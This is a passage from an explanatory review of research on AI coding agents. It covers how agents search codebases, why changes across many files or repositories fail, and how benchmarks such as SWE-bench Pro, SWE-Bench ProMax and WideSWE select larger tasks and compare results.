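A more serious limitation is that none of the methods could compile a patch and test it on the crash before submitting it. They probably fixed fewer crashes as a result, although in Live-kBench, testing patches this way did not raise the share that matched the developers' fix. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the developers' fix far more often in Live-kBench than any method here fixed a crash, perhaps because Bai and colleagues deliberately chose hard bugs.

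Among 6,946 fixed kernel bugs that Bai and colleagues examined, the median fix changes one file and five lines, so the amount of code to write is not the main difficulty. But those lines must respect rules that nobody has written down as tests, such as the order in which parts of the kernel may lock shared data. In one case, a developer fixed a crash in the networking code by keeping a shared object alive for longer. The developer had found the right place but overlooked that some connections have no such object, so the fix caused a new fault and needed a second fix in the same function.

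### Agents that find the code and still fail

Agents also fail many times after a successful search in ordinary runs, where nobody gives them a location. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analyzed 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds. In one of their experiments on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 opened at least one file from the gold patch in 490 tasks. It normally resolves 66% of the tasks, or 330. Opening a right file in the other ten tasks would therefore let it resolve at most ten more.

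But an agent that opens the right file may not know it is the right one. On average, agents in the SWE-agent scaffold looked at about eight files per task, and most were not in the gold patch. Whenever GPT-5 opened a file from the gold patch, Kim and colleagues told it that the file was relevant. This raised its resolve rate by 4.6 percentage points, or 23 tasks. Opening a right file in the ten tasks where it had not done so could have added at most ten.

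A real agent can't get such confirmation from the gold patch, so Kim and colleagues also tried sending the message when at least three of six other models had opened the same file. GPT-5 then resolved 69% of the tasks, a gain of three points that could be chance. About half of the files it was told were relevant weren't in the gold patch.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the failed runs by where they went wrong. For the five strongest models in SWE-agent, the agent edited the right functions but submitted a wrong patch in 65% to 69% of the failed runs on Verified. Agents met this standard if they edited at least half of the functions in the gold patch, so some of them missed part of the change. With a 70% cutoff, wrong patches to the right functions were still the most common type of failure for all five models.

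In 40% of these wrong patches, the agent had reached the right code but then went wrong, which Kim and colleagues call coherence collapse. Usually it edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In 97 of the 914 failures they classified, the agent wrote something close to the gold patch and later overwrote or damaged it. In five of those cases, the agent had written the exact gold patch, and all five earlier versions passed the tests when Kim and colleagues submitted them.

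One suggestion is to save a version once it passes the existing tests. This would not always work, because the existing tests may not cover the bug, as in the library program. The possible gain is also modest. Only 30 of the 97 damaged patches had matched the gold patch exactly or almost exactly, and those 30 make up about 3% of the 914 failures.

Better search results do not necessarily lead to more solved tasks either. NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, had a small model explore each repository and write a page of notes for a larger model, which then attempted the fix. They tested this on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which need changes to 3.4 files on average. The notes named 57.5% of the needed files in the tasks the larger model solved and 55.2% in the tasks it failed.

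In these figures, a more complete list of files from the small model made little difference. Only about a quarter of the solved tasks came with a complete list. The larger model could also search for itself, and the figures don't show whether it found the missing files in the other solved tasks or managed without them.

NS and colleagues also tested four larger models on 99 newer bugs, with and without the notes. The notes raised the average resolve rate by 1.8 points. The three weaker models gained 2 to 5 points, while GPT-5.2, the strongest, lost 4. Neither the average change nor any single model's change was statistically significant, but the pattern makes sense if stronger models already find most of what the notes contain.

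### Where better search should help most

The agents in these experiments mostly worked on well-known Python projects, and some of the models could identify the right files from memory. Search may therefore be harder in other projects than it was in these experiments. When an agent misses the right code, it usually fails the task. Agentless solved only one of the 82 tasks in which it found none of the right lines.

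Kim and colleagues found many more search failures on PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The table shows where SWE-agent's failed runs went wrong, as a share of all failures.

| Where the run went wrong | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5, PolyBench | Seven models, SWE-bench Verified | Seven models, PolyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer than half the needed files | 7% | 19% | 19% | 47% |
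| Opened the files but saw fewer than half the needed functions | 4% | 41% | 9% | 25% |
| Saw the functions but edited fewer than half of them | 21% | 9% | 15% | 9% |
| Edited at least half of them but submitted a wrong patch | 68% | 31% | 57% | 19% |

GPT-5 failed to reach the right functions in 11% of its unsuccessful runs on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60% on PolyBench. The cause could be PolyBench's additional languages, less familiar projects or wider changes, since it is harder to find all the code that needs changing when a fix spans more files. Whatever the cause, an agent's main weakness on Verified may not be its main weakness on other projects.

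Good search can also save time and money. Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) found that agents spend an average of 48% of their turns locating the fault before they write their first patch. Their separate search system, SHERLOC, ranks a correct file first in 84% of SWE-bench Lite tasks. When they gave its results to five models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the agents used 23% fewer tokens in total, and their resolve rate rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

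SHERLOC also explains the likely cause of a bug and suggests a fix, so the location alone may not account for all of the improvement. Bad advice can also do harm. In one of the ten combinations of model and scaffold, the agent resolved 76% of the tasks for which SHERLOC's explanations were best. On tasks with the worst explanations, it resolved less than the 62% it achieved overall without SHERLOC. Part of this gap may exist because SHERLOC explains easy bugs better, and the agent would have fixed those anyway.

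Agents should have the most room for improvement in the largest codebases, where they find the right file less often, as LinuxFLBench showed for the Linux kernel. Sourcegraph, which sells code search and so has an interest in the result, tested this idea with CodeScaleBench, a set of 370 tasks. With the company's search tool, the agents' file recall rose from 0.127 to 0.277, but they still missed nearly three-quarters of the needed files.

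Higher recall also doesn't guarantee more completed tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reviews 164 scholarly works and many records from practice, and concludes that improving one part of a system often doesn't improve the final result. Even when a search tool returns the right file, the agent may overlook it in a long prompt, lack other code needed to understand it, or not use it.

All-or-nothing scoring can also hide improvements in search. If a better tool helps an agent find two of four needed files instead of one, recall doubles, but the task will usually still score zero.

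## Why changes across many files fail

A change to many files can fail because the agent leaves out a file or makes edits that do not fit together. In two benchmarks from 2026, one of refactorings and one of changes spanning several repositories, the best agents completed just over 40% of the tasks. The number of files explains only part of the difficulty, because some wide changes repeat one simple edit hundreds of times while others need a new decision in every file.

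### One change from start to finish

For example, the library's switch from due dates to due hours affects fifty files. The agent has to change the definition of the field `loan.due`, find everything that depends on it, update each place, run the tests and decide when the work is finished.

A mistake in a shared definition spreads to every file that uses it. If the agent stores local time and the maintainers wanted universal time, fifty files can be consistent with one another and still be wrong. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of changes that span several repositories, describes a real case from Sentry, a service that tracks software errors. One program had to send another the details of an error as a structured record. The agent instead used a plain string in both programs and in the test it added. The receiving program passed its 18 local tests but then rejected requests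 in the required format.

The agent then has to find everything that uses the definition. A text search for `loan.due` would miss a web page that calls the same value `item.due` and a monthly report that reads it straight from the database. Agents also start editing before they have a full list. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a study of bugs that need edits in several places, gives an example from Jackson Databind, a Java library for reading and writing data. The developers' fix made similar edits at 26 places in 16 files. Anthropic's Claude Code edited three of those files. Codex edited two, plus two others that needed no change. Nashid and colleagues suggest that an agent list all the places before editing any, then check them off.

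The fifty files do not all need the same edit. One compares the due date with today's date, another prints it in an email, and a third counts the days a book is late. Mistakes also show up in different ways. In Python, checking whether a date is later than a value with both a date and a time stops the program with an error. Checking whether the two are equal returns `False` without an error, so a reminder that should go out on the due date is never sent.

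An agent can also update the start of a function and leave the rest unchanged. In Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, one function had to handle text in two formats. Three of the four agents that Nashid and colleagues tested converted the text at the top of the function but did not update the comparisons further down. The original test still failed, and so did tests that had passed before.

When a test fails after a wide change, the agent has to work out why. It may have missed a file, or the test itself may still create loans in the old format. Some agents make this harder by testing too rarely. Google's Gemini CLI made three edits in a row, without compiling or testing in between, more than twice as often in failed attempts as in successful ones.

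Finally, the agent may stop too soon. In one WideSWE task, a bug affected two related libraries of web page components, Base UI and Material UI. The agent recognized that both needed changes, repaired Base UI, got its tests to run, and finished without changing Material UI. A high limit on steps doesn't prevent this. On another task, an agent made 769 requests to its model and still left one of the two repositories unchanged, although it had planned early on to change both.

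### How errors multiply

All-or-nothing scoring lowers the success rate as the number of edits grows, even if the errors are independent. For n files, each correct with probability p, this independent-error model gives:

```
P(all correct) = p^n
```

| Chance of success per file | 4 files | 11 files | 20 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 31% | 12% |
| 95% | 81% | 57% | 36% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |

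A small difference in the success rate per file becomes a large one over the whole change. If an agent improved from 95% to 99% per file, its success rate on one-file tasks would rise by only four percentage points, but its success rate on 20-file tasks would more than double.

The model predicts too low a success rate when one action covers many files. To rename `loan.due` to `loan.due_at`, an agent can write a short script that replaces the name everywhere. If the script has a 95% chance of being right, so does the whole rename, whether it covers four files or 400.

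A compiler can also catch many of the errors that come with changing more files. In a language such as Java or C++, if a function now takes a time and some file still passes it a date, the program won't build, and the compiler lists the places that don't match. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of files, but the compiler reports four out of five of these mistakes and the agent corrects them. Only 1% of files stay wrong, and the success rate for a 20-file change rises from 36% to 82%. The compiler can't catch a mistake that is valid code, such as an hour in the wrong time zone. In the study by Nashid and colleagues, between 94% and 100% of each agent's patches compiled, but the share that fixed the bug ranged from 27% to 93%.

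The model's estimate is too high when each file is also harder to edit correctly in a wide change. A change to a program's design spreads widely because many parts depend on that design, and the agent has to understand those parts to edit them correctly. If its success rate per file falls from 95% on narrow changes to 90% on wide ones, it completes 31% of 11-file changes instead of 57%.

A drop in success rate therefore doesn't show what caused the drop. In SWE-bench-Live, for example, success falls steeply as patches get larger, which could be due to more chances to fail, harder edits, or both.

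### Refactorings in seven languages

In *SWE-Bench ProMax*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected for changes across many files, which earlier benchmarks mostly lack. They searched GitHub projects with at least 500 stars for commits since January 2025 that had "refactor" in the message and changed both tests and other files. Of 29,782 candidates, they kept 170 from 70 repositories, in Python, Java, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Rust.

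They dropped changes that touched only one file, edited few lines, or followed a very simple pattern. Experts then worked with a language model to write a new description of each task, because a commit message such as "refactor auth module" is too vague for an agent to act on. They also removed tests that required details missing from the description or that rejected other correct solutions. Flawed tests are therefore a less likely explanation for the failures here than in SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken.

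Most of these tasks are not pure refactorings, so they can have tests that fail before the change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 65% of them as changing an interface, the names and inputs through which other code uses a component. Tests written for the new interface would usually fail on the old code. The model also classified 44% of the tasks as adding features and 41% as fixing bugs.

The gold patches edit an average of 11.5 source files and 261.6 lines, and 30% of them edit more than ten files. The widest task comes from F Prime, NASA's framework for flight software. Its developers had put number types, platform settings and build switches in one header, a file of shared definitions that other C++ files include, so any small edit to it forced almost the whole framework to recompile. The task is to divide up the header's contents and switch the rest of the code to a new header without changing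 how the software behaves. The developers' change covers 244 files, including tests. It adds 591 lines and removes 514, or about two of each per file.

A script could do much of this work, since many files need the same new line at the top. It might not handle everything, because the change also includes templates that generate code and files that control the build.

Another task in the benchmark resembles the library's change from days to hours. PlantUML, a program that draws diagrams from text, treated a day as the smallest unit in its project schedules, and the task is to let schedules use hours. The developers' change covers 94 files, fewer than half as many as in F Prime, but edits about 40 lines per file, compared with fewer than five in F Prime. The PlantUML task probably requires many more separate decisions, although F Prime would look harder by number of files.

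The table shows the results of six models in two scaffolds. Each attempt could take up to 300 steps and cost up to $10.

| Model | Resolved with mini-SWE-agent | Average steps | Resolved with OpenHands | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.8% | 25 | 41.2% | 115 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6% | 100 | 38.8% | 118 |
| GLM-5 | 22.9% | 109 | 36.5% | 114 |
| Qwen3.5 | 20.6% | 155 | 36.5% | 141 |
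| Kimi-K2.5 | 26.5% | 85 | 32.9% | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.5% | 58 | 19.4% | 51 |

Scores on wide changes depend on both the model and the scaffold. GPT-5.2 got the best result, 41.2%, in OpenHands, but resolved only 21.8% in mini-SWE-agent. It took more than four times as many steps in OpenHands, which suggests that it had been stopping too early in mini-SWE-agent. But extra steps can't fully explain the better scores in OpenHands, because GLM-5 gained almost 14 points with about the same number of steps and Qwen3.5 gained 16 points with fewer. OpenHands's special tools for editing files may also have helped.

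Results by language don't follow the number of files. The last column below averages the six models' resolve rates in OpenHands.

| Language | Tasks | Average source files | Average resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 15.2 | 62% |
| C++ | 22 | 16.0 | 42% |
| Rust | 22 | 11.0 | 36% |
| Go | 23 | 9.4 | 30% |
| Java | 26 | 16.8 | 27% |
| Python | 29 | 7.0 | 27% |
| TypeScript | 28 | 7.5 | 24% |

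Python and TypeScript have the narrowest tasks and some of the lowest scores, while C has wide tasks and by far the highest score. Compilers may be part of the reason, since Python code can run with a missed edit that would stop a C program from building. But Java has a strict compiler too, and its score is no better than Python's. The samples are also small, and 25 of the 28 TypeScript tasks come from one project, Angular. The table shows only that other differences between tasks can outweigh the number of files, not that wide changes are easier.

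Shi and colleagues believe that the most common failure is an incomplete refactoring. They compared the number of files edited in the gold patches with the number that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 edited. The distributions were similar for changes of up to about five files, but the 90th percentile was about ten files for the agents' patches and about 20 for the gold patches. The agents often changed the central code correctly but missed other code that called it, configuration files, documentation or test data.

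The gap shows that agents make narrower changes than developers do, but not how many tasks they failed for that reason. Leaving out a page of documentation wouldn't make a test fail, and some problems have a correct solution with fewer edits. Failed attempts took more steps than successful ones, so the agents weren't simply giving up early. Some kept making edits and undoing them without reaching any new files.

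Stronger models released since this test appear to handle large professional changes better. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the data company's own merged pull requests, nearly all from a repository with 43 million lines of code. With three attempts per task, Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 at least once. This is an easier standard than a single attempt, and the result comes from the best of several scaffolds, which Snowflake developed itself. Changes spanning Java and C++ still passed in only 55% of attempts, compared with 80% for changes to Java alone.

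### Bugs that need edits in several places

The number of files says nothing about how different the edits are. Nashid and colleagues use a measure called hunk divergence, which takes both the number and the variety of the hunks into account:

```
divergence = ln(n) × (average dissimilarity over all pairs of hunks)
```

Here n is the number of hunks. The dissimilarity of two hunks runs from 0 to 1 and depends on their wording, the grammatical structure of their code, and whether they are in the same file. The library's late-fee fix has two almost identically worded hunks in different files. If their dissimilarity were 0.3, the divergence would be 0.69 × 0.3, or 0.21. Fifty hunks with the same average dissimilarity would score 1.17, even if one script could make all fifty edits. The measure also leaves out whether one edit depends on another, as Nashid and colleagues acknowledge.

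They also sorted bugs into five classes by how far apart the hunks are, then tested four agents on 404 bugs with at least two hunks each, 372 in Java and 32 in Python. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex on GPT-5, Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the small model Qwen3-coder-flash. The table shows the share of bugs each agent repaired.

| Where the hunks are | Bugs | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
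|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function or class | 65 | 100% | 92% | 49% | 25% |
| Different parts of one file | 201 | 93% | 85% | 50% | 32% |
| Neighbouring files | 72 | 88% | 90% | 26% | 19% |
| Distant files or packages | 51 | 92% | 92% | 35% | 24% |
| Scattered across the repository | 15 | 87% | 73% | 33% | 13% |
| All | 404 | 93% | 87% | 43% | 27% |

These rates are much higher than those on SWE-Bench ProMax, partly because the changes are smaller. Two-thirds of the bugs are in a single file, and the average bug spans fewer than four hunks. The agents also knew that the project had failing tests and could run the ones that exposed the bug. Most benchmarks hide these tests, so an agent that misses a place it needed to change may never find out.

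Nashid and colleagues conclude that dispersion strongly influences success. That fits the weaker agents better than the stronger ones. Gemini CLI repaired about half the bugs within a single file but less than a third of the others. Codex did as well on bugs in distant files as on bugs in a single function. Its rate was lower for scattered bugs, but there were only 15 of these, and repairing three more would have brought the rate back to 93%. Divergence differs more consistently between failed and successful repairs. Its median was higher for failed repairs for every agent, although the difference was small for Claude Code (0.47 versus 0.40).

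In the same study, Codex edited every file in the developers' fix for 75% of the bugs, Claude Code for 66%, Gemini CLI for 49% and Qwen Code for 40%. Claude Code repaired at least 108 bugs without editing all the files that the developers had changed. In one of these, a program crashed when it compared missing values. The developers removed one file, added a safe comparison to a second and used it in a third. Claude Code added the necessary checks only to the third file, and all the tests passed. An unedited file is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the fix is incomplete.

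In the bug Closure-157, however, leaving out a file did break the fix. The bug is in Closure Compiler, Google's tool for compressing JavaScript, and the developers fixed it with seven hunks in three files. Claude Code and Codex each edited two of the files. Claude Code's patch fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex's fixed 10, but both patches broke two tests that had passed before. The edited files used a new way of storing the names of an object's properties, but the third file was still written for the old one.

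If the agents had counted only the tests they repaired, both patches would have looked like progress. The two new failures were the best clue to what the patches missed, because they came from a part of the program that neither agent had touched. Nashid and colleagues recommend that agents treat such a failure as a sign of a missed edit and look for code that depends on what they changed.

Twelve of the 404 bugs were not repaired by any agent. These had more hunks than average (5.7 compared with 3.8), but seven of them each required changes to only one file. For seven of the 12, at least one agent edited all the right files and still failed. Agents can therefore fail at difficult edits even when the edits are all in the same file.

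### Mobile apps, with and without the right files

*MobileDev-Bench* (Fakorede, Upadhyay et al., 2026) tested how much it helps to be told which files to edit when a change spans many files. Its 407 tasks come from 19 mobile apps, including Thunderbird and WordPress for Android. The gold patches edit an average of 12.9 files and 335 lines (medians of 5 and 93). In 41% of the tasks, the change includes more than one kind of file, such as program code, translations and build settings.

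The experiment used four models in an extended version of Agentless, the system that follows a fixed sequence of steps. In one setting the system found the files itself, and in the other it received the list of files from the gold patch. The table shows how many tasks the two best models solved.

| Files in the gold patch | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5, own search | Claude Sonnet 4.5, files given | GPT-5.2, own search | GPT-5.2, files given |
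|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 11 | 18 | 11 | 14 |
| 2–3 | 89 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4–5 | 52 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6–10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 or more | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 407 | 17 | 23 | 13 | 18 |

Having the list of files helped mostly with one-file tasks. Without it, the four models solved 28 different tasks between them. The median gold patch was 7 lines long for those tasks and 106 lines long for the 379 that no model solved.

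Much of the drop on wide changes comes from the system around the language models, so the results are weaker evidence against the models than they look. When the system searched for the files itself, its average patch edited only 1.0 to 1.1 files, depending on the model. A system that nearly always edits one file can't complete a six-file change, however good the model is. The few multi-file tasks it solved were probably ones where the tests checked only part of the change.

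When given the files that needed changes, the models edited more files but still not all the necessary ones. GPT-5.2 edited 1.3 files on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited 3.6. On tasks with 11 or more files, the models edited between 8% and 35% of the files they were given. Even when given the right file, Claude succeeded on only 25% of one-file tasks. Under the independent-error model, that would give a success rate of about 6% for two files and 2% for three, and its actual rate for tasks with two or three files was 3%. We would therefore expect very few successes on changes across many files here, even if coordinating edits added no special difficulty.

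The other two models solved fewer tasks when given the files. Qwen3-Coder fell from 13 to 10, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 13 to 8. Fakorede and colleagues attribute most of these losses to unnecessary edits. The system showed the model only short excerpts when it searched for files itself, but whole files when it was given the list. In one Thunderbird task, the correct fix adds one line that clears a log at the start of a function. Qwen3-Coder made exactly this edit when it saw an excerpt, but when it saw the whole file, it also moved a similar line in another function, and the tests failed.

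A list of existing files also can't include files that the developers created. This accounted for one of Qwen3-Coder's losses, where the gold patch put some of the code in a new file. More importantly, Agentless goes through its stages in order, whereas an agent that moves freely between searching, editing and testing can discover another file halfway through the work. Agentless's results therefore probably understate what current agents can do with changes across many files.

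### Changes across several repositories

Some changes extend beyond a single repository. If the library's program and the city's mobile app are separate projects, adding a due hour to loans requires changes in both. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in 103 groups of related projects and found 109,233 pull requests that linked to another repository in the same group. They built 120 tasks from these, half bug fixes and half features. The change covers two repositories in 107 tasks and three in the other 13. The agent can also see up to 20 related repositories that need no change.

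Every affected repository has to pass all its fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. For a task with k repositories, the score is:

```
success = y1 × y2 × … × yk
```

Each y is 1 if that repository passes and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the whole product zero. The researchers rewrote some of the tests in 88 tasks, mostly so that correct solutions with different names or error messages could pass.

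The table shows the share of tasks that each combination of model and scaffold solved.

| Model and scaffold | Bug fixes | Features | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 42% | 43% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 48% | 27% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42% | 28% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 33% | 32% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 38% | 15% | 26.7% |
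| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 30% | 10% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 22% | 0% | 10.8% |

Most of the models did much worse on features, which also have larger patches. GPT-5.6-sol did about equally well on both. Its score again depended on the scaffold, but this time the better scaffold made fewer requests to the model, averaging 87 per task compared with 135.

GPT-5.6-sol in Codex completed at least one repository in 83% of the tasks, nearly twice the share in which it completed every repository. In the two-repository tasks, it completed 63% of the repositories. If success in one were independent of success in the other, it would solve 40% of these tasks, and it solved 43%. For three-repository tasks, the same assumption gives 30%, and it solved 38%. Successes in related repositories therefore coincide slightly more often than they would by chance, but most of the gap between completing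 one repository and completing the task arises because a task requires success in every repository, so the chances of success in each are multiplied.

All seven combinations succeeded less often on three-repository tasks than on two-repository tasks. Task type could explain part of this difference for most of them, because all 13 three-repository tasks are features. The samples are also very small. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex solved five of the 13, and one more would have raised its rate to 46%, above its two-repository rate.

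In most of its failures (41 of 69), this agent made real changes to every affected repository, but at least one repository still failed its tests. In another 26, it didn't recognize everything that had to change, and in the remaining two it knew what to do but didn't do it. Gemini, by contrast, identified the necessary work but never completed it in just over half of its failures, usually because it was still investigating or planning when the run ended.

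Wang and colleagues then tested whether handling each repository separately helps. They ran GPT-5.6-sol in Codex in two ways on the 89 tasks whose description made sense for each repository alone. In the joint runs, one agent worked on all the repositories together. In the separate runs, each affected repository got its own run, with the same description and no access to the others. A task counted as solved only if all its repositories passed.

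| | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved (of 29) | 10 | 13 |
| Features solved (of 60) | 26 | 19 |
| All tasks solved (of 89) | 36 | 32 |
| Average requests to the model per task | 95 | 297 |

Separate runs used three times as many requests as the joint run and solved slightly fewer tasks. Twelve tasks succeeded only in the joint run and eight only in the separate runs, a difference that could easily be chance. For features, the split was 11 to 4 in favor of the joint run. That is stronger evidence, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

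Giving each repository to a separate agent helped mostly when the joint run had skipped a repository. Separate runs passed 12 of the 20 repositories that the joint runs had failed without editing, but only five of the 53 that the joint runs had edited and still failed. One task required the same new rule in Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby libraries. The agent in the joint run decided the task was about Go and used the Python code only as a reference. The separate runs completed all three libraries because each agent had only one to work on and could not overlook it.

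But separate agents can't check how the other repositories work. In a task from Ansible, one program had to read records that another program stored. The agent in the joint run looked up the table and field names in the second program's code. The agent in the separate run had to guess them, and it queried a field called `started` when the real name was `started_at`.

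## Benchmarks that select for larger changes

Most SWE-bench tasks require editing only one file, so researchers have built benchmarks whose tasks need larger changes. Agents usually score lower on these than on SWE-bench Verified. The size of the changes explains only part of that gap, because every way of collecting larger tasks also changes the kind of work involved, and larger tasks are harder to grade fairly. In 2026, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the best known of these benchmarks, to be broken.

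### Four ways to get larger tasks

The simplest way to select for larger changes is to exclude small patches. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) excludes changes of 1 to 10 lines, and reports that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. But line count only roughly measures how far a change spreads. A new 300-line feature can sit in a single file, while renaming a function can take one line in each of 30 files. Excluding small patches also favors features, which tend to need more lines than bug fixes, and removes short fixes that take days to find.

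Some benchmarks use a kind of work that usually touches many files. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses version upgrades. The agent starts from one release of a project and has to make the changes listed in the release notes for the next. The tasks are very wide, but many of the edits are unrelated because a release bundles separate changes.

The edits in a refactoring are more closely related to each other. SWE-Bench ProMax selects refactorings from project histories, while *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 new refactoring requests that engineers wrote for existing projects. However, some refactorings repeat one mechanical edit many times. Tests can also check little of the work, because a refactoring should not change how the program behaves.

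Authors can also write large tasks entirely by hand. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 of these, such as porting Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, from the language Go to Rust. Such tasks can be any size, but writing them takes so much work that there are few. In most of the 20, the agent builds or rebuilds a program instead of changing an existing one.

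The last way to select for larger changes is to require changes in several repositories, as WideSWE does. These changes always span more than one project, but they can still be small in each. The requirement would also exclude every change from a company that keeps all its programs in one repository, however widely the change is spread.

| Benchmark | Selection rule | Tasks | Mean files edited | Mean lines edited | Mean repository size | Best score |
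|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | More than 10 lines | 1,865 | 4.1 | 107 | – | 80.3%, Claude Mythos 5, company's own run, June 2026 |
| SWE-EVO | One release to the next | 48 | 20.9 | 611 | 363 files, 78,000 lines | 39.6%, GLM-4.7, SWE-agent, 2026 |
| SWE-Bench ProMax | Refactoring commits | 170 | 11.5 | 262 | – | 41.2%, GPT-5.2, OpenHands, August 2026 |
| SWE Atlas, refactoring | Requests written by engineers | 70 | About 7 | About 215 | – | 54.8%, Claude Fable 5, Claude Code, 2026 |
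| SWE-Marathon | Projects written by hand | 20 | – | – | – | Under 30%, best of 13 combinations, June 2026 |
| WideSWE | Two or three repositories | 120 | – | – | – | 42.5%, GPT-5.6-sol, Codex, 2026 |

The patch sizes for SWE Atlas are estimates, because *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) reports only that the benchmark's solutions have about twice as many changed lines and 1.7 times as many file edits as those in SWE-bench Pro. The scores come from different models, limits and grading rules, so they don't show which benchmarks are harder.

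### The tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI, takes its tasks from 41 repositories. Scale AI published 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects and keeps 858 tasks from 12 others secret, so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The remaining 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 startups.

Deng and colleagues looked for pairs of consecutive commits with new fail-to-pass tests instead of starting from issues, so they could include changes for which nobody had filed an issue. The average gold patch edits 4.1 files and 107.4 lines, compared with 1.25 files and 14.3 lines in SWE-bench Verified.

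But the selection rule is better at removing tiny patches than at selecting very wide changes, which are still rare. Deng and colleagues write that they kept only changes to multiple files, yet their breakdown includes single-file tasks. Only about 20 to 30 tasks, or 3% to 4% of the public set, change ten or more files. At Google, about 10% of reviewed changes edited ten or more files, although that count includes tests.

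Success fell sharply as the number of files rose. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 still resolved more than 10% of the tasks with ten or more files, while open models resolved almost none. In a group this small, 10% is two or three tasks. The result also shows that errors are far from independent. An agent with independent errors would need about an 80% chance of success per file to complete 10% of ten-file changes. It would then complete about 40% of four-file changes, but GPT-5 resolved only 26% of all tasks in those runs.

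Many of GPT-5's failures had little to do with the size of the change. In 394 of its 541 failed runs, it never submitted a patch. A language model reviewed the ends of these runs and attributed 380 of the failures to mistakes in using the tools.

Each task has a much fuller description than in SWE-bench. People rewrote the problem statement and added a list of requirements. Where the tests depend on particular names, they also added an interface that specifies new functions and classes. In one task, Open Library has to look up books in Google Books when Amazon has no record of them. The problem statement doesn't name any files to edit, but the requirements list four, including the one that has to fall back to Google Books and the one that has to accept it as a source. The interface gives the name, inputs, outputs and location of each new function.

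An agent with this description hardly has to search. The failures are consistent with this, since the wrong file was the main problem in only 5% of the incorrect patches that Claude Opus 4.1 submitted and 9% of GPT-5's. These shares may leave out some search failures, because an agent that found three of four files could be counted as having an incomplete solution. Still, SWE-bench Pro mostly tests writing a specified change, so its scores are weak evidence of how well agents find the right code.

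Deng and colleagues also ran two models with the problem statement alone. GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute this to tests that reject valid solutions with different names or behavior. Some of the drop could also come from the extra searching, or from requirements that a good engineer would have worked out. Either way, the more detailed description roughly tripled the scores with the same code and tests. Two benchmarks with equally wide changes could therefore have very different scores just because one describes its tasks in more detail.

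### From 23% to 80%

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that is real progress, but the starting point was artificially low because the 23.3% is GPT-5's score in runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's leaderboard, also lists runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. In those runs, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 41.8% instead of 25.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7% instead of 17.6%. Measured from about 42%, the rise is 38 points instead of 57, so about a third of the reported rise came from lifting the limits.

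The companies that make the models reported the highest scores on SWE-bench Pro. R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's figures from June 2026 as 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's as 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, about 15 points higher than on Pro. When Pro came out, the gap for leading models was about 50 points.

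Companies choose their own scaffolds and limits, so other organizations test the models in a common setup. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives the model only a terminal. The table compares CAIS's results with the companies' and Scale's. Scale ran Opus 4.5 in SWE-agent and the other two models in mini-SWE-agent.

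| Model | Company's figure | CAIS, Codex | CAIS, Terminus-2 | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% | – |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% | 45.9% |

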